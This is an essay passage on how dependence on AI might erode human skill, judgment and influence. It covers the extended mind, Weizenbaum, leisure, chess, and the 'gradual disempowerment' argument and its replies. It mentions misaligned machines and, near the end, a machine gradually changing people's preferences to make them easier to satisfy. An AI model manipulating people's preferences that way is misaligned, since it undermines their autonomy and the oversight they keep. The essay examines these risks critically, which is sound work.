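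Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. They did not have to ask who owned Otto's notebook. In *The Notebook*, a story in Philosophy Now, Otto copies his notes onto a laptop, and his nephew installs the program that searches them. Anyone who controls that program has some control over what Otto in effect believes. With a language model, that would be a company with millions of customers. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people were attached to. After complaints, it restored the model to paying customers within days. Withdrawing a model is poor service if the model is only a tool, but closer to injury if it is part of its users' minds. Changing it secretly would then be closer to tampering with their beliefs. Anyone convinced by Clark and Chalmers therefore has reason to accept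 depending on machines but to insist on strict terms for renting them.

### Weizenbaum's limits

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to some uses of computers, no matter how well the computers performed. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. He responded in 1976 with the book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book's subject as the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only people ought to do.

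Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains the distinction in Weizenbaum's book of the same name between *deciding*, a calculation someone could eventually program, and *choosing*, which takes judgment and involves emotion. John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question itself "a monstrous obscenity".

Weizenbaum had two objections. One was that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. If that makes them worse judges, comparing their judgments with people's should reveal it. The other was that a machine should not sentence anyone, even if it could do so well. If experienced lawyers consistently considered a program's sentences fairer, without knowing which were the program's, someone who shares his view could still say that a defendant deserves a judge who knows what it is to lose a year of one's life. But this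 principle harms the defendant if the human judge is harsher or less consistent, as professionals often were when psychologists compared them with formulas. One compromise would be to let defendants choose between a human judge and a program.

Reserving some judgments for people would also keep a few people in practice, provided they made the judgments themselves and didn't just sign what a machine had written. Weizenbaum had a broader worry. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that computers had strengthened the pressures pushing man towards "an ever more mechanistic image of himself". People who came to regard judgment as slow calculation might see little point in developing it.

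### Keynes, Danaher and Bostrom

John Maynard Keynes hoped that people freed from necessary work would cultivate themselves more. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high, and that people might work 15 hours a week. Their real problem would then be how to live "wisely and agreeably and well". Keynes was nervous about this because he thought people had been trained too long to strive, and he found the way the rich of his day spent their leisure very depressing.

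He was about right about income but badly wrong about working hours. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a paper in the Marxist tradition, calls the hope of abundant leisure a fantasy, because machines reduce the labour needed for each product without shortening the working day. An employer whose staff can do the work in half the time may ask them to do twice as much. That explains the past century well, but it assumes that employers still want people's labour. If they didn't, people would have the leisure even if they didn't want it.

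In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied involuntary leisure in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had almost unlimited time to read, but borrowed only about half as many library books as before. They were also poor and despondent, so this doesn't show what people with secure incomes would do.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. He worries more about machines taking over the rest of life and making people passive. His preferred remedy is a life built around games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's broad definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Such games could exercise reasoning, skill and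 courage without producing anything people need.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, points out that people without jobs would still have plenty of other reasons to make an effort, such as keeping fit or bringing up children. But a drug might make people fit, and a machine might be better at comforting a child. If technology could do all of this, most reasons to make an effort would disappear too. Bostrom thinks people could still enjoy activities for their own sake and set themselves goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts.

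### Chess after the machines

People evidently don't need to be the best at something, or even useful, to practise it. Chess is the best test of this. A phone program can now beat a human player, yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov.

However, people's own skill has lasted best where the rules require it. Tournament organisers forbid computers and search players for hidden devices. In official correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all games between the leading players end in draws, and few people follow them.

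Most of those 100 million members play rarely or badly, so chess shows that a useless skill can survive among people who like it, but not that most people would have one. Chess was also a game before machines could play it, so nobody had to find a new reason to learn it. Mental arithmetic is a less comforting precedent because people used to be paid for it. It too has survived as a sport, but the Mental Calculation World Cup attracts only a few dozen competitors. Diagnosis or accountancy could end up like either chess or mental arithmetic.

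### Influence without work

Danaher's players would still depend on somebody else to supply their food and keep order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose control over those who do, without any machine seizing power. They call this *gradual disempowerment*:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
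2. AI will gradually take over these roles.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer ways to press them.
4. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely.
5. So people could lose their influence permanently.

A strike works only if somebody needs the strikers, so people could lose this leverage if machines did their work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) links this loss to enfeeblement, arguing that each time a government makes decisions without people, they lose some of the expertise they would need to contest later decisions, until they can still vote but have no real power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that teams of people and AI could win business from people working alone, even if the teams' work was less in keeping with human values.

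A published reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that the machines' earnings would go to their human owners. Governments could tax the machines and share out the money, and people with money would still decide what culture to buy. The reply therefore expects either that a few people will end up with nearly all the power or that the machines will be misaligned, meaning that they don't pursue what people want. Its author guesses that the disempowerment of everyone by well-aligned machines is about ten times less likely than these two dangers. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned machines, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

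This is a strong reply for the owners, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on shares or a state payment depends on the government to keep protecting that income. People can also keep formal ownership after losing control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend the money.

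Kings did not give up their powers quietly, though. Charles I fought a civil war, lost and was executed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and picture a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, perhaps before machines can replace them. That seems likely while employers and armies still need people. Later resistance would have less leverage, and fewer of those resisting might understand the systems they wanted to change.

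### Facts and values

Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone could foresee the future. If machines never failed, no owner could withdraw them, and everyone had a secure income, Russell's practical danger would be gone. Some people would still think it a loss if hardly anyone understood anything difficult, while others would see a population freed from drudgery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about power. People might be numerous and prosperous but have no influence over where civilisation was going, and deciding whether they had lost too much would require judging which kinds of influence matter.

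| Question | Evidence that would help | What would remain a matter of values |
|---|---|---|
| Will people stop learning what machines can do? | Whether people keep up skills that machines took over decades ago | Whether someone is worse off without a skill she never needs |
| Is an ability that depends on a machine one's own? | How often people lose access, and how much changes to the machine alter their beliefs | Whether it matters that a person can do something unaided |
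| Should machines pass sentence? | Whose sentences are fairer and more consistent | Whether a defendant is owed a human judge |
| Can people live well without necessary work? | What people with free time and secure incomes do with it | Whether an achievement that nobody needs is worth as much |
| Would people lose their influence? | Who owns the machines, and how governments treat people who pay no taxes | Whether people should keep control if machines would govern better |

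Asking people in such a society whether they were happy would not settle the questions in the last column. Russell points out that experience changes people's preferences, and that a machine might gradually change them to make them easier to satisfy. People who grew up with such machines might be as content without mathematics as most readers are without 12,000-line songs.
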